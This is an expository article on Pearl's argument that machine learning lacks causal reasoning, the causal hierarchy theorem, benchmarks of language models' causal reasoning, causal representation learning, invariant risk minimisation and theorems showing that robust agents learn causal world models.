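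Pearl also presented *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning*, the paper that accompanied the talk, as a keynote at a conference on web search and data mining in February 2018. It compares machine learning to evolution, a slow process of adjustment that took millions of years to give eagles superb eyesight. Humans built telescopes in barely a thousand years because they could imagine changes to their environment and ask "What if?" Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer such a question about "interventions not encountered before", such as a ban on cigarettes. He concluded that such systems "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", meaning AI with human-level intelligence.

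The paper lists seven tasks that Pearl thought machine learning at the time could not do, including removing the effect of confounders, adapting to changed conditions and recovering from missing data. For example, if patients who feel worse tend to skip their follow-up appointment, the recovery rate among those who attend will be too high, and correcting it requires a model of why the others stayed away.

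Pearl described a program for answering questions about causes. Its inputs are a causal graph, a question and some data. The program first uses the graph to derive a formula that answers the question, such as the adjustment formula, or reports that no formula exists. It then estimates the formula's value from the data. Pearl thought deep learning was excellent for the estimation but could not supply the graph.

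In May 2018, Pearl made his case to the public in *The Book of Why*, written with the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). He told the magazine that it was "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations are insufficient. He also said he was very impressed by machine learning, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

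In their *Wall Street Journal* essay *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) imagine a drugstore that lets a program called Charlie set its prices. In the store's records, changes in the price of toothpaste do not correlate with changes in sales, so Charlie recommends a higher price. Sales then fall. The previous manager had changed the price only when competitors changed theirs, so customers had no reason to shop elsewhere. When only this store raised its price, they went to its competitors.

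Pearl also meant to challenge statisticians. In *Judea Pearl*, a 2018 interview in Amstat News, he said his unofficial reason for writing the book was "to incite a rebellious spirit among rank-and-file statisticians".

Pearl gave the fullest later version of the argument in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019). It was the cover feature of the March issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists (UCLA Samueli, *CS professor looks at how AI can use causal reasoning*, 2019). Much of the text is the same as in the 2018 version, but Pearl softened several claims.

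| | January 2018 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning and human-level AI | Without it, machine learning "cannot serve as the basis" | A "necessary (though not sufficient)" ingredient |
| What associational systems cannot reason about | Actions, experiments and explanations | "(Novel) actions", experiments and causal explanations |
| Tasks to which the limits do not apply | Not discussed | Prediction, diagnosis and recognition |
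| Reply on curve fitting | In the main text | In a footnote |

The word "novel" is the most important change. A system can learn the effects of an action by trying it, so the claim is much easier to defend if it covers only actions the system has never tried.

### The steps of the argument

Pearl did not number his premises, but the argument of 2018 can be set out like this:

1. Nobody can answer all the questions at one level of the hierarchy from information at lower levels alone.
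2. Machine learning systems optimise some property of observed data, so they have only associational information.
3. Therefore they cannot, in general, answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
4. Human-level intelligence requires the ability to answer such questions.
5. Therefore machine learning cannot produce human-level intelligence unless it also has a causal model.

Few people would dispute that intelligence requires some grasp of what would happen if one acted differently, since planning depends on it. Pearl's argument therefore depends mainly on whether the mathematics of his hierarchy is correct and whether he describes accurately how machines learn.

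### The causal hierarchy theorem

When Pearl spoke of a mathematical fact in 2018, he and others had already published examples of causal questions that could not be answered from observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2020.

Let M* be the SCM that produces the data. They say that a higher level "collapses" to a lower one, relative to M*, if every SCM with the same observed variables that agrees with M* on everything at the lower level also agrees with it on everything at the higher level. If interventions collapsed to associations, any SCM that fitted the observational data could be used to answer every question about interventions correctly, even if its equations were wrong.

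According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the SCMs in which any such collapse occurs form a set of Lebesgue measure zero. The measure is over an encoding of SCMs that counts two models as one if they agree on every counterfactual. Lebesgue measure is the usual mathematical notion of length, area or volume. For example, a line on a sheet of paper has measure zero because it has no area, and a dart thrown at random at the paper has zero probability of hitting it.

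Between the two lowest levels, collapse never happens at all. For any SCM, there is another that gives exactly the same observational data but different effects of interventions. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, a treatment does nothing, and treatment and recovery are as unrelated as two coin tosses. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. In a rival model, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

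| Kind of patient | Doctors' choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without treatment | Treat | Recovers |
| Recovers with or without treatment | Do not treat | Recovers |
| Recovers in neither case | Treat | Does not recover |
| Recovers only with treatment | Do not treat | Does not recover |

Again, half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover. But if doctors treated everyone, 75% would recover under the rival model and 50% under the original one. No one could distinguish the two models using only records of who got the treatment and who recovered, even if the records covered billions of patients.

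The theorem has limits that the press interviews left out. It does not rule out causal inference with added assumptions such as a causal graph, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. Where there is no collapse, at least one higher-level question cannot be answered from lower-level data alone, but others may be answerable.

The theorem also applies to people. A statistician with the same records and no other knowledge could not tell whether the treatment works either. The theorem therefore counts against machine learning only if learning systems have nothing but associational information.

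### Do learning systems only observe?

Pearl was right that changing what a system optimises does not lift it to a higher level. The level depends on how the data arose. In the hospital example, a predictor trained on the doctors' records made a helpful treatment look harmful. If a coin toss had decided who got the treatment, the same predictor would still be fitting a curve, but it would output recovery rates of 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without, which are the correct results of the two interventions.

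Reinforcement learning systems produce interventional data, because they choose actions and observe the results. Pearl partly acknowledged this in 2018, when he wrote that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by carrying out the actions available to them. Schölkopf wrote more directly in 2019 that reinforcement learning "sometimes effectively directly estimates do-probabilities", at least when a system learns from its own current behaviour. Confounding returns when the system learns from records of someone else's decisions, since hidden factors may have influenced both the decisions and the results.

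Charlie had this problem. If it had raised the price of toothpaste in a few randomly chosen weeks and compared sales, it would have learned that a higher price drives customers away. Microsoft's advertising system already made small random changes for a similar purpose.

Pearl and Mackenzie allowed that machines could reach the higher levels in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. This contradicts the general claim that learning systems have only associational information, but the exception is limited. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and its bad moves do no harm, but a government cannot repeatedly ban cigarettes to learn the effects.

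Language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a more serious difficulty for Pearl's argument. They first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which is a purely associational task with respect to the words. But the text includes repair manuals, histories of alcohol prohibition and reports of clinical trials. A sentence such as "In a randomised trial, 70% of treated patients recovered" is an observation about text, but it contains interventional information about patients. A system that learns from such sentences has second-level information, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not prevent it from answering second-level questions.

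*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that systems can learn strategies for experimenting to discover causes without ever acting during training, and can use those strategies once they are able to act. Explanations in the training data help, but active learning can be much more effective, and confounding is still a challenge for passive learners. The experiments relied on simplifying assumptions, so they mainly establish that such learning is possible in principle.

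Current AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, do experiment. An agent debugging a program can change one line, rerun it and compare the results, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

The premise that machine learning systems have only associational information was therefore a fair description of many systems in 2018, but it is false for the leading systems of 2026. Pearl told Quanta Magazine that the work he saw was about diagnosis, such as labelling a picture "cat" or "tiger", and an image classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs fits his account.

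### Assumptions without a special language

A defender of Pearl can accept all of this and reply that success on such data still requires causal assumptions. An experiment shows the effect of a particular action on the people who took part. Predicting the effect of six aspirin tablets from a trial of one requires an assumption about how the body handles larger doses. Similarly, a language model that predicts the results of a cigarette ban has to generalize from other bans in other places. Text also mixes sound trials with badly confounded studies, and a learner needs a way to tell which are reliable.

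For counterfactuals, a theorem supports the reply. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a second version of the hierarchy theorem that does not depend on a measure. They showed that the SCMs whose experimental facts determine all their counterfactual ones form a "meager" set, meaning one that is topologically negligible, even when the time order of all the variables is known. It follows that data cannot verify any assumption strong enough to give counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general. They compare this to the "no free lunch" results in statistics, which show that no method can learn without some assumption about where its data come from.

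The reply is correct, but it doesn't rescue the original argument. Humans cannot verify these assumptions either, and they answer counterfactual questions every day. Nor do the assumptions have to take the form of a graph that a person gives to the machine. A system might absorb from text the belief that a drug works in much the same way in two hospitals, as a medical student does. (Later theorems address whether a system that copes well with changed conditions must have learned a causal model.)

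Researchers also disagree about whether causal assumptions need their own language. Pearl told Amstat News that earlier statisticians could not have written down the assumptions they needed even if they had known them. He said that probability theory cannot express the statement that the rooster's crow does not cause the sun to rise.

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, disagree. They argue that ordinary probability is enough, provided that one writes down a joint distribution for every situation of interest, including the hypothetical ones. In their main example, people with headaches choose their own dose of aspirin. Z is how bad the headache is at first, T is the dose and Y is how long the headache lasts:

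T = Z^a × ε_T,  Y = (Z^b / T^c) × ε_Y

The ε terms are random noise. The number c measures how well aspirin works, a measures how much more of it people take for a worse headache, and b measures how much longer a worse headache lasts. All the variables are positive, and their logarithms follow normal distributions.

If b is large enough, people who take more aspirin have longer headaches even though the drug works, because their headaches were worse to begin with. Mlodozeniec and colleagues plot a case with a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1. With their values for the noise, people who chose twice the dose would have headaches about 55% longer on average.

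To find the effect of assigning a dose, they add a second set of variables, Z*, T* and Y*, for a world in which someone else sets the dose. They then state how the two worlds are related. Headaches are equally bad at first in both, and the distribution of Y* given T* and Z* is the same as that of Y given T and Z. But T* no longer depends on Z*. The rules of probability then give the average length of a headache at an assigned dose t:

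E[Y*] = t^(−c) × constant

With c = 1, doubling everyone's dose halves the average headache. The do-operator appears nowhere in the calculation.

The same method works for counterfactuals, where Mlodozeniec and colleagues think it has an advantage. Suppose a friend took some aspirin before an exam, but her headache still lasted for hours. Would it have gone in time for the exam if she had taken more? The standard calculation with an SCM holds every background factor fixed. But one of those factors might be a small manufacturing error in the tablets she took, which different tablets would not have had. Writing out both the actual and the counterfactual world lets one choose which factors they share.

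Mlodozeniec and colleagues still make causal assumptions, such as that aspirin acts the same way in both worlds. A survey of people who chose their own doses cannot test this assumption, because it contains no data from the second world. The assumption serves the same purpose as Pearl's rule that an intervention leaves all the other equations unchanged. They regard the dispute as mostly semantic, since Pearl uses "statistical" for associations among observed variables, while they use it for any probability model. They also consider the causal toolbox useful. Their argument does not affect the hierarchy theorem, but it refutes the idea that a system is limited to associations simply because it is built on probabilities.

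### Tests on language models

Several research groups have tested how well language models reason about causes. One test is CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions from random causal graphs. Each question describes a graph in words and gives some probabilities. The questions cover all three levels of the hierarchy, and the program computes the correct answers using Pearl's rules. More than 20 other evaluations have used its data.

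The results look impressive. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and found that current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, regularly score over 90%. Early language models did little better than chance. But Clarke and colleagues then looked for ways to get the answers without causal reasoning, and found several:

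- They trained a random forest, a simple and much older type of predictor, on superficial features of the questions, and it reached 87%.
- They deleted the background conditions and the description of the graph, without which the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.
- They trained four smaller language models on CLadder questions. The four had scored between 52% and 64% beforehand, and all of them passed 94% after 16,000 examples, regardless of size.

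One of the shortcuts, comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated people, is a particular problem for a test of causal reasoning. Many questions about a treatment's effect give both rates and ask whether the treatment would help, and the comparison nearly always gives the right answer. Relying on that comparison is the mistake that makes the treatment in the hospital example look harmful, so a model that could not tell seeing from doing would do well on these questions.

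Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the high scores is that the models were trained on CLadder data and learned its patterns. They also report that models that score high on CLadder do no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with a similar design. The deletions show that a high score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models cannot reason causally, since a competent person who saw only the two recovery rates might also guess that the option with the higher rate was better. The failure on CounterBench is stronger evidence of a weakness.

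*CausalT5k* (2026) tests directly for confusion between seeing and doing. It includes 1,360 cases in which an association makes a wrong causal claim tempting. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of these cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7.7% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. The improvement is large, but "no" is the right answer in every case, so a model could also improve its score just by becoming more sceptical.

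Models seem to do worse on counterfactuals, the top level of Pearl's hierarchy. In *METER* (2026), a test based on passages of text, Gemini 3 Pro identified causal relations with 93.5% accuracy, close to the human average of 95.8%. On counterfactual questions, the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-Thinking scored 72.5% after seeing a few worked examples, compared with a human average of 91.0%.

These tests all have fixed answers, unlike a question about banning cigarettes. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. They took the questions from sources such as Quora and alternative-history forums. Because the questions have no single right answer, they scored the explanations. Another model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into a graph of claims and checked whether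 the answer's text supported each causal link. It also graded the answer against a list of question-specific points, such as whether it stuck to the premise and covered the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two marks. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and the lowest score was 52.0.

Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide weak causal reasoning. But their check on causal links measures whether an answer states its reasoning clearly, and they say it does not fully test whether the reasoning is true of the world. The score of 64.6 is also not a percentage of correct answers, and without scores for human experts on the same scale, it is hard to know how bad it is. The winner, GPT-5.5, comes from the same company as the judge, which may have helped it.

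### The forecast eight years later

In 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine could answer questions about interventions that nobody had tried. Language models now answer such questions, often sensibly. When asked what would happen if a country banned cigarettes, a leading model discusses smoking rates, smuggling, lost tax revenue and the health of future generations, and it can revise its answer if the ban covers only one city. It can also explain why Charlie's price rise failed, or apply the adjustment formula to a table of patients. It makes more mistakes on counterfactuals than on simpler questions, and some high test scores exaggerate its ability.

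Pearl also told Quanta Magazine that within perhaps ten years, people would program conceptual models of reality into machines. Only after that would machines propose such models themselves and test them against evidence. He asked whether a robot scientist could plan experiments and answer open scientific questions. AI agents now plan and run experiments, at least in software, but their developers skipped the step that Pearl put first. They began by training models to predict text, without giving them a causal graph of the world.

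Pearl concluded in 2018 that human-level AI could not come from "model-blind" learning alone. He could still defend that conclusion by saying that today's systems are not model-blind, because they have picked up a model of reality from what people have written. That may well be true. But if so, a system could acquire a causal model through training, and the need for one would no longer be an objection to machine learning.

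## What did causal representation learning propose, and what came of it?

Pearl's methods start from variables that someone has already named and measured, such as severity, treatment and recovery. A program that recognises objects in photographs starts from hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and pixels do not cause one another. The causes and effects involve the objects, the light and the position of the camera, and nobody gives the program a list of these. Deep learning researchers who wanted to use causal models therefore needed a way to derive variables from raw data.

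In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations as a central problem for both AI and causality. They called this causal representation learning and hoped it would make systems more robust. Image classifiers often fail when the blur or viewpoint changes, and socio-economic conditions at clinics in Thailand affected the accuracy of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. They also hoped that a system with separate parts for separate mechanisms could reuse most of those parts in a new environment and relearn only a few.

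### One change at a time

A causal graph splits a joint distribution into one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable given its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Πᵢ P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ)

Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, each factor can change while the others stay fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues add the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in the distribution usually comes from a change in only a few of these factors. In a factorization that does not follow the causal arrows, the same small change will tend to alter many factors at once.

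*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of rain, which causes people to open umbrellas. Suppose it rains 20% of the time in one city and 50% of the time in another, but people in both cities react to rain the same way.

| | Dry city | Wet city |
|---|---|---|
| **Following the arrow** | | |
| Probability of rain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
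| Probability of an open umbrella, given rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of an open umbrella, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Against the arrow** | | |
| Probability of an open umbrella | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Probability of rain, given an open umbrella | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Probability of rain, given no open umbrella | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Both halves of the table describe the same two cities, but switching from the dry city to the wet one requires one new number in a model that follows the causal arrow and three in a model that goes against it.

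The hypothesis is hard to test because it is limited to "small" changes and to what "usually" happens. A pandemic changes how people work, shop and travel all at once, but a defender could reply that this is not a small change. A test would therefore need to specify in advance which changes are small.

### Why one dataset is not enough

Many researchers had hoped that a neural network could learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled images alone. In such a representation, each number stands for one underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning one this way is impossible without further assumptions about both the method and the data.

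A simple case shows why. Suppose a set of pictures varies only in the size and brightness of one object, and that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new quantities:

u = (size + brightness) / √2,  v = (size − brightness) / √2

The variables u and v, each a mixture of size and brightness, are also independent and have the same bell curve, and one can calculate size and brightness from them. A learner that has only the pictures can therefore describe them equally well with either pair. The theorem covers any set of independent factors that have a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to mix all of them completely without changing the distribution of the data.

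Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random starting values and each method's settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out good models without knowing the true factors, and no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

Three of them, including Schölkopf, later co-wrote the 2021 programme. The theorem does not rule out methods that use more information, which data from several environments can provide. If brightness varies more in a second set of pictures while size varies as before, only the distribution of brightness changes in the description by size and brightness, but the distributions of both u and v change in the other description. Two methods from 2019 were designed to use differences of this kind.

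### Learning the arrow from the speed of adaptation

Bengio and colleagues used such changes to work out which of two variables, A and B, is the cause. Their method has four steps:

1. Train two models on plenty of data. One learns P(A) and P(B | A), and the other learns P(B) and P(A | B). Both fit the data equally well.
2. Change the distribution, for example by changing P(A), without telling the learner what has changed.
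3. Let both models relearn from a few examples of the new data, and record how well each predicts them along the way.
4. Increase the belief in the arrow of the model that adapted faster.

For the last step, they represent the belief that A causes B by σ(γ), where γ is an adjustable number and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. They then adjust γ to reduce

−log [σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)]

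Here L is the likelihood that each model assigned to the new examples while it was adapting. If the A→B model did better, reducing the formula's value raises γ. A computer can therefore learn the arrow's direction by adjusting γ in small steps, as it does when training a neural network.

The correct model should adapt faster because it has fewer parameters to relearn. If each variable has N possible values and only P(A) changes, the correct model has to relearn N − 1 parameters and the incorrect one N² − 1, which is 9 and 99 when N = 10. In 10,000 simulated runs with N = 10, the correct model typically did adapt faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples and closed with more data. In another experiment, the learner did not observe the causal variables directly, and recovering them correctly from the data gave a better score. All the data were synthetic, and Bengio and colleagues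 called these perhaps the simplest possible settings. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) later proposed a version that takes less computation because it measures the models' errors on the new data instead of how fast they adapt.

Bengio and colleagues expected a smaller advantage if the change affected P(B | A) instead of P(A). In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) found that the advantage could reverse. They showed that adaptation speed depends mainly on how far the parameters have to move, not simply on how many there are. When the cause changes, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the wrong model as for the correct one, where K is the number of values each variable can take. When an intervention sets the effect, the wrong model can be closer to its target.

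In the dry city, for instance, suppose a law made people keep an umbrella open 99% of the time, whatever the weather. The correct model would have to raise the probability of an umbrella on dry days from 0.10 to 0.99, a large change on the scale the models use. By Le Priol and colleagues' measure, the squared distance to move is about 20% smaller for the model with the wrong arrow.

In their simulations with 20 values per variable, the wrong model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The correct model still adapted faster on average when changes to the cause and to the effect were equally common. But when they generated the original distributions in a different way, the correct model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause and none after changes to the effect. Adaptation speed is therefore good evidence of causal direction only if we can assume something about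 what is likely to change, whereas the original method was supposed to work with unknown changes.

### Looking for what stays the same

The other method of 2019 came from a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen presented in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). The procedure relies on the fact that intervening on variables other than Y does not change how Y depends on the full set of its direct causes. Peters had earlier worked with both Schölkopf and Bottou.

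Their procedure takes data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experiments. For every possible set of variables, it tests whether Y depends on that set in the same way in all environments. It discards the sets that fail and reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes. The true set of direct causes should pass, so a variable missing from some passing set might not be a cause.

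One example uses data from experiments that switched off single genes in yeast. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the experiments than in ordinary conditions, so the empty set of causes failed the test. After Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the remaining difference was not significant, so YPL273W passed as a possible cause.

Researchers can use the procedure without knowing which variables the interventions affected, as long as none of them affected Y itself. The procedure also controls the probability of reporting a false cause, but it often reports few causes. If all the environments are the same, every set that fits one fits the rest, and the procedure may report none. It also needs named variables, and the number of sets to test doubles with each added variable. With 20 variables there are already more than a million sets, so testing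 every set of pixels is impractical.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to neural networks. It gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most of camels show deserts, so the classifier learns to recognise the landscape and fails on a cow on a beach. If cows appear on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference is a sign that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

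They illustrate the mathematics with three variables:

X₁ := N₁,  Y := X₁ + N_Y,  X₂ := Y + N₂

X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The noise terms N₁ and N_Y have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, while N₂ always has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y is 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ in the first environment and 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ in the second. In both, most of the weight is on X₂, which is nearly a copy of Y, and the mean squared error is below 1. Predicting from X₁ alone gives an error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, but the coefficient is 1 in both. It is also the only one of these rules whose error would not change if someone set X₂ to a million.

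Invariant causal prediction would reject even the true cause in this example, because the size of the errors differs between the two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the best prediction rule be the same. They divide a network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average error in environment e, the problem is to

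minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, does only the first part. The added constraint rules out features such as grass, because the best way to use them differs from place to place.

The constraint is difficult to compute, since checking it requires finding the best classifier for every candidate representation. The practical version lets Φ make the whole prediction, multiplies the result by a dummy number w and fixes w at 1. Training then minimises

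Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

If the slope is zero in an environment, making the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error there. In the three-variable example, predicting from X₁ alone gives zero slope in both environments. The best prediction from X₂ alone multiplies it by 0.95 in one environment and by 0.98 in the other, so no single nonzero multiple of X₂ avoids the penalty. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

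The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled digits from 0 to 4 as one class and from 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A classifier that used only a digit's shape could therefore be at most 75% accurate. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

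| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and did far worse than guessing on the test. One trained with invariant risk minimisation mostly ignored colour, and its accuracy came within about six percentage points of a network given images without colour. But the problem was built to suit the method, with one misleading feature whose reliability differed between the training environments.

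The mathematical guarantee covers only linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the input. For a 100-dimensional input, it requires roughly 52 environments if the representation keeps 50 dimensions, and 199 if it keeps only one. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as deep networks, though two environments were enough for the coloured digits.

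"Invariant Risk Minimization" ends with a dialogue between two invented students. One doubts Schölkopf's view that recognising a digit means inferring a cause from its effect, arguing that people usually label images by looking at them, so the image causes the label and P(label | image) should be stable. The other agrees that ordinary training then has a good chance of success. The students also wonder whether treating different groups of people as environments could help find a fair rule that works for all of them.

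### Tests against ordinary training

The practical penalty was a poor substitute for the constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one case, the shape bit is wrong 10% of the time, while the colour bit is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

In this case, with labels of +1 and −1, one predictor takes its sign from the shape bit and gives an output of size 0.96 when the colour bit agrees with shape and 0.29 when it does not. It uses colour, yet its penalty is zero in both environments, because scaling all its outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the error. It also has a lower training error than the best predictor from shape alone, so the practical method selects it. The method was meant to protect against a misleading colour, but if the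 colour bit is wrong 90% of the time in use, this predictor's mean squared error is 0.76, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.36 for shape alone.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that invariant risk minimisation never did better than ordinary training on another version of the coloured digits, while removing the colour worked perfectly. The experiments used the method's original code and tried two ways of dividing the data into environments.

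Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped to invent the method, published the largest comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, in 2020. They trained 45,900 neural networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They gave every algorithm the same number of attempts to find good settings, because earlier researchers had often not explained how they chose theirs and might have used the test data.

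Ordinary training matched or beat the best results in the field. On the PACS dataset, for example, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Part of that improvement probably came from the larger networks that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, but the other algorithms in their study used the same networks and had no general advantage over ordinary training.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average accuracies across five of these datasets of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for invariant risk minimisation. Invariant risk minimisation was 1.5 points ahead on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places and the closest of the five to the problem of cows and camels, but that lead is within the margin of error. On the largest dataset, it was seven points behind.

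These results show that a causal motivation did not make the method a better choice in practice, and that success on coloured digits was weak evidence about natural images. They do not refute the link between causation and invariance. In most of the datasets, a change of domain alters how the images look but probably not which label belongs to an image, so unstable rules pose little risk to ordinary training. The student in the dialogue predicted something close to this.

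### What a robust agent must know

Meanwhile, systems without an explicit causal model were adapting to more and more tasks. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether such systems need causal knowledge, and proved that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that produces its data.

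The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent in the dry city gets a point for correctly predicting whether it will rain. We tell the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will be as usual. The total probability of rain is q + 0.2(1 − q), so the best choice changes from "no rain" to "rain" at q = 0.375. We can then calculate the usual probability of rain, 0.2, from the value of q at which the agent switches.

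Next we tell the agent that everybody will have to open an umbrella. An agent that confused seeing with doing would raise its probability of rain to 0.69 and bet on rain even if q were zero. A robust agent still switches at 0.375, which shows that umbrellas do not cause rain. With enough such questions, we can recover the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that directly or indirectly affect the agent's score.

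The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score.
- The best way to decide depends on the distribution of the environment, so that the agent cannot succeed by always following the same rule.
- The agent does well under every mixture of "local" interventions on every variable in the environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for example by setting it to a constant or adding two to it.
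- The agent knows which shift has occurred, but cannot retrain. Adapting to an unknown shift is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.
- Each variable has a finite number of values, and the model includes all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.

Even then, the theorem holds only for almost all tasks, because in rare cases a variable's effects cancel out exactly. If the agent is good but not perfect, one can recover an approximate model, which may lack some of the weaker arrows. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best score, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables. They also proved the converse, that an agent with a causal model can work out a good decision rule for any such shift.

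An agent that responds correctly to every possible intervention obviously knows something about the effects of interventions, so the third assumption could be said to almost contain the conclusion. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent's decisions seem to require knowing only the effect on one quantity, the score, yet they reveal the causal relations among all the variables behind it, including hidden ones. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains why. To keep the score high whatever happens, an agent must know how the score's direct causes affect it, then how the causes of those causes affect them, and so on.

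The answer is mathematically convincing, but the assumption still limits conclusions about real systems, because nobody has shown that any language model or robot copes with every intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts has learned part of the causal model, but their theorems do not establish how much.

### From single decisions to long plans

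The first assumption excludes most robots, since a robot's movements change the situation it faces next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment. It also gives an algorithm for extracting the causal model from such agents, and applies the results to tasks where the agent makes a series of decisions while seeing only part of the situation.

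Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. Here a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. (The term has no settled meaning, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.)

They again use the agent's choices to recover the model. Imagine a robot and a heavy door that shuts itself, and suppose we want to know how often a push opens the door. We let the robot choose between two goals: to push 100 times and open the door at most k times, or to push 100 times and open it more than k times. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal. If it changes its choice when k is about 70, the probability is about 0.7. The error in an estimated probability P is at most

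√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle, and 1 − δ is its chance of success as a share of the best possible chance. For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. The bound shrinks as the goals get longer, so an agent that can carry out long plans must have an accurate model. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no model at all, because it can choose the best action without revealing any of the probabilities.

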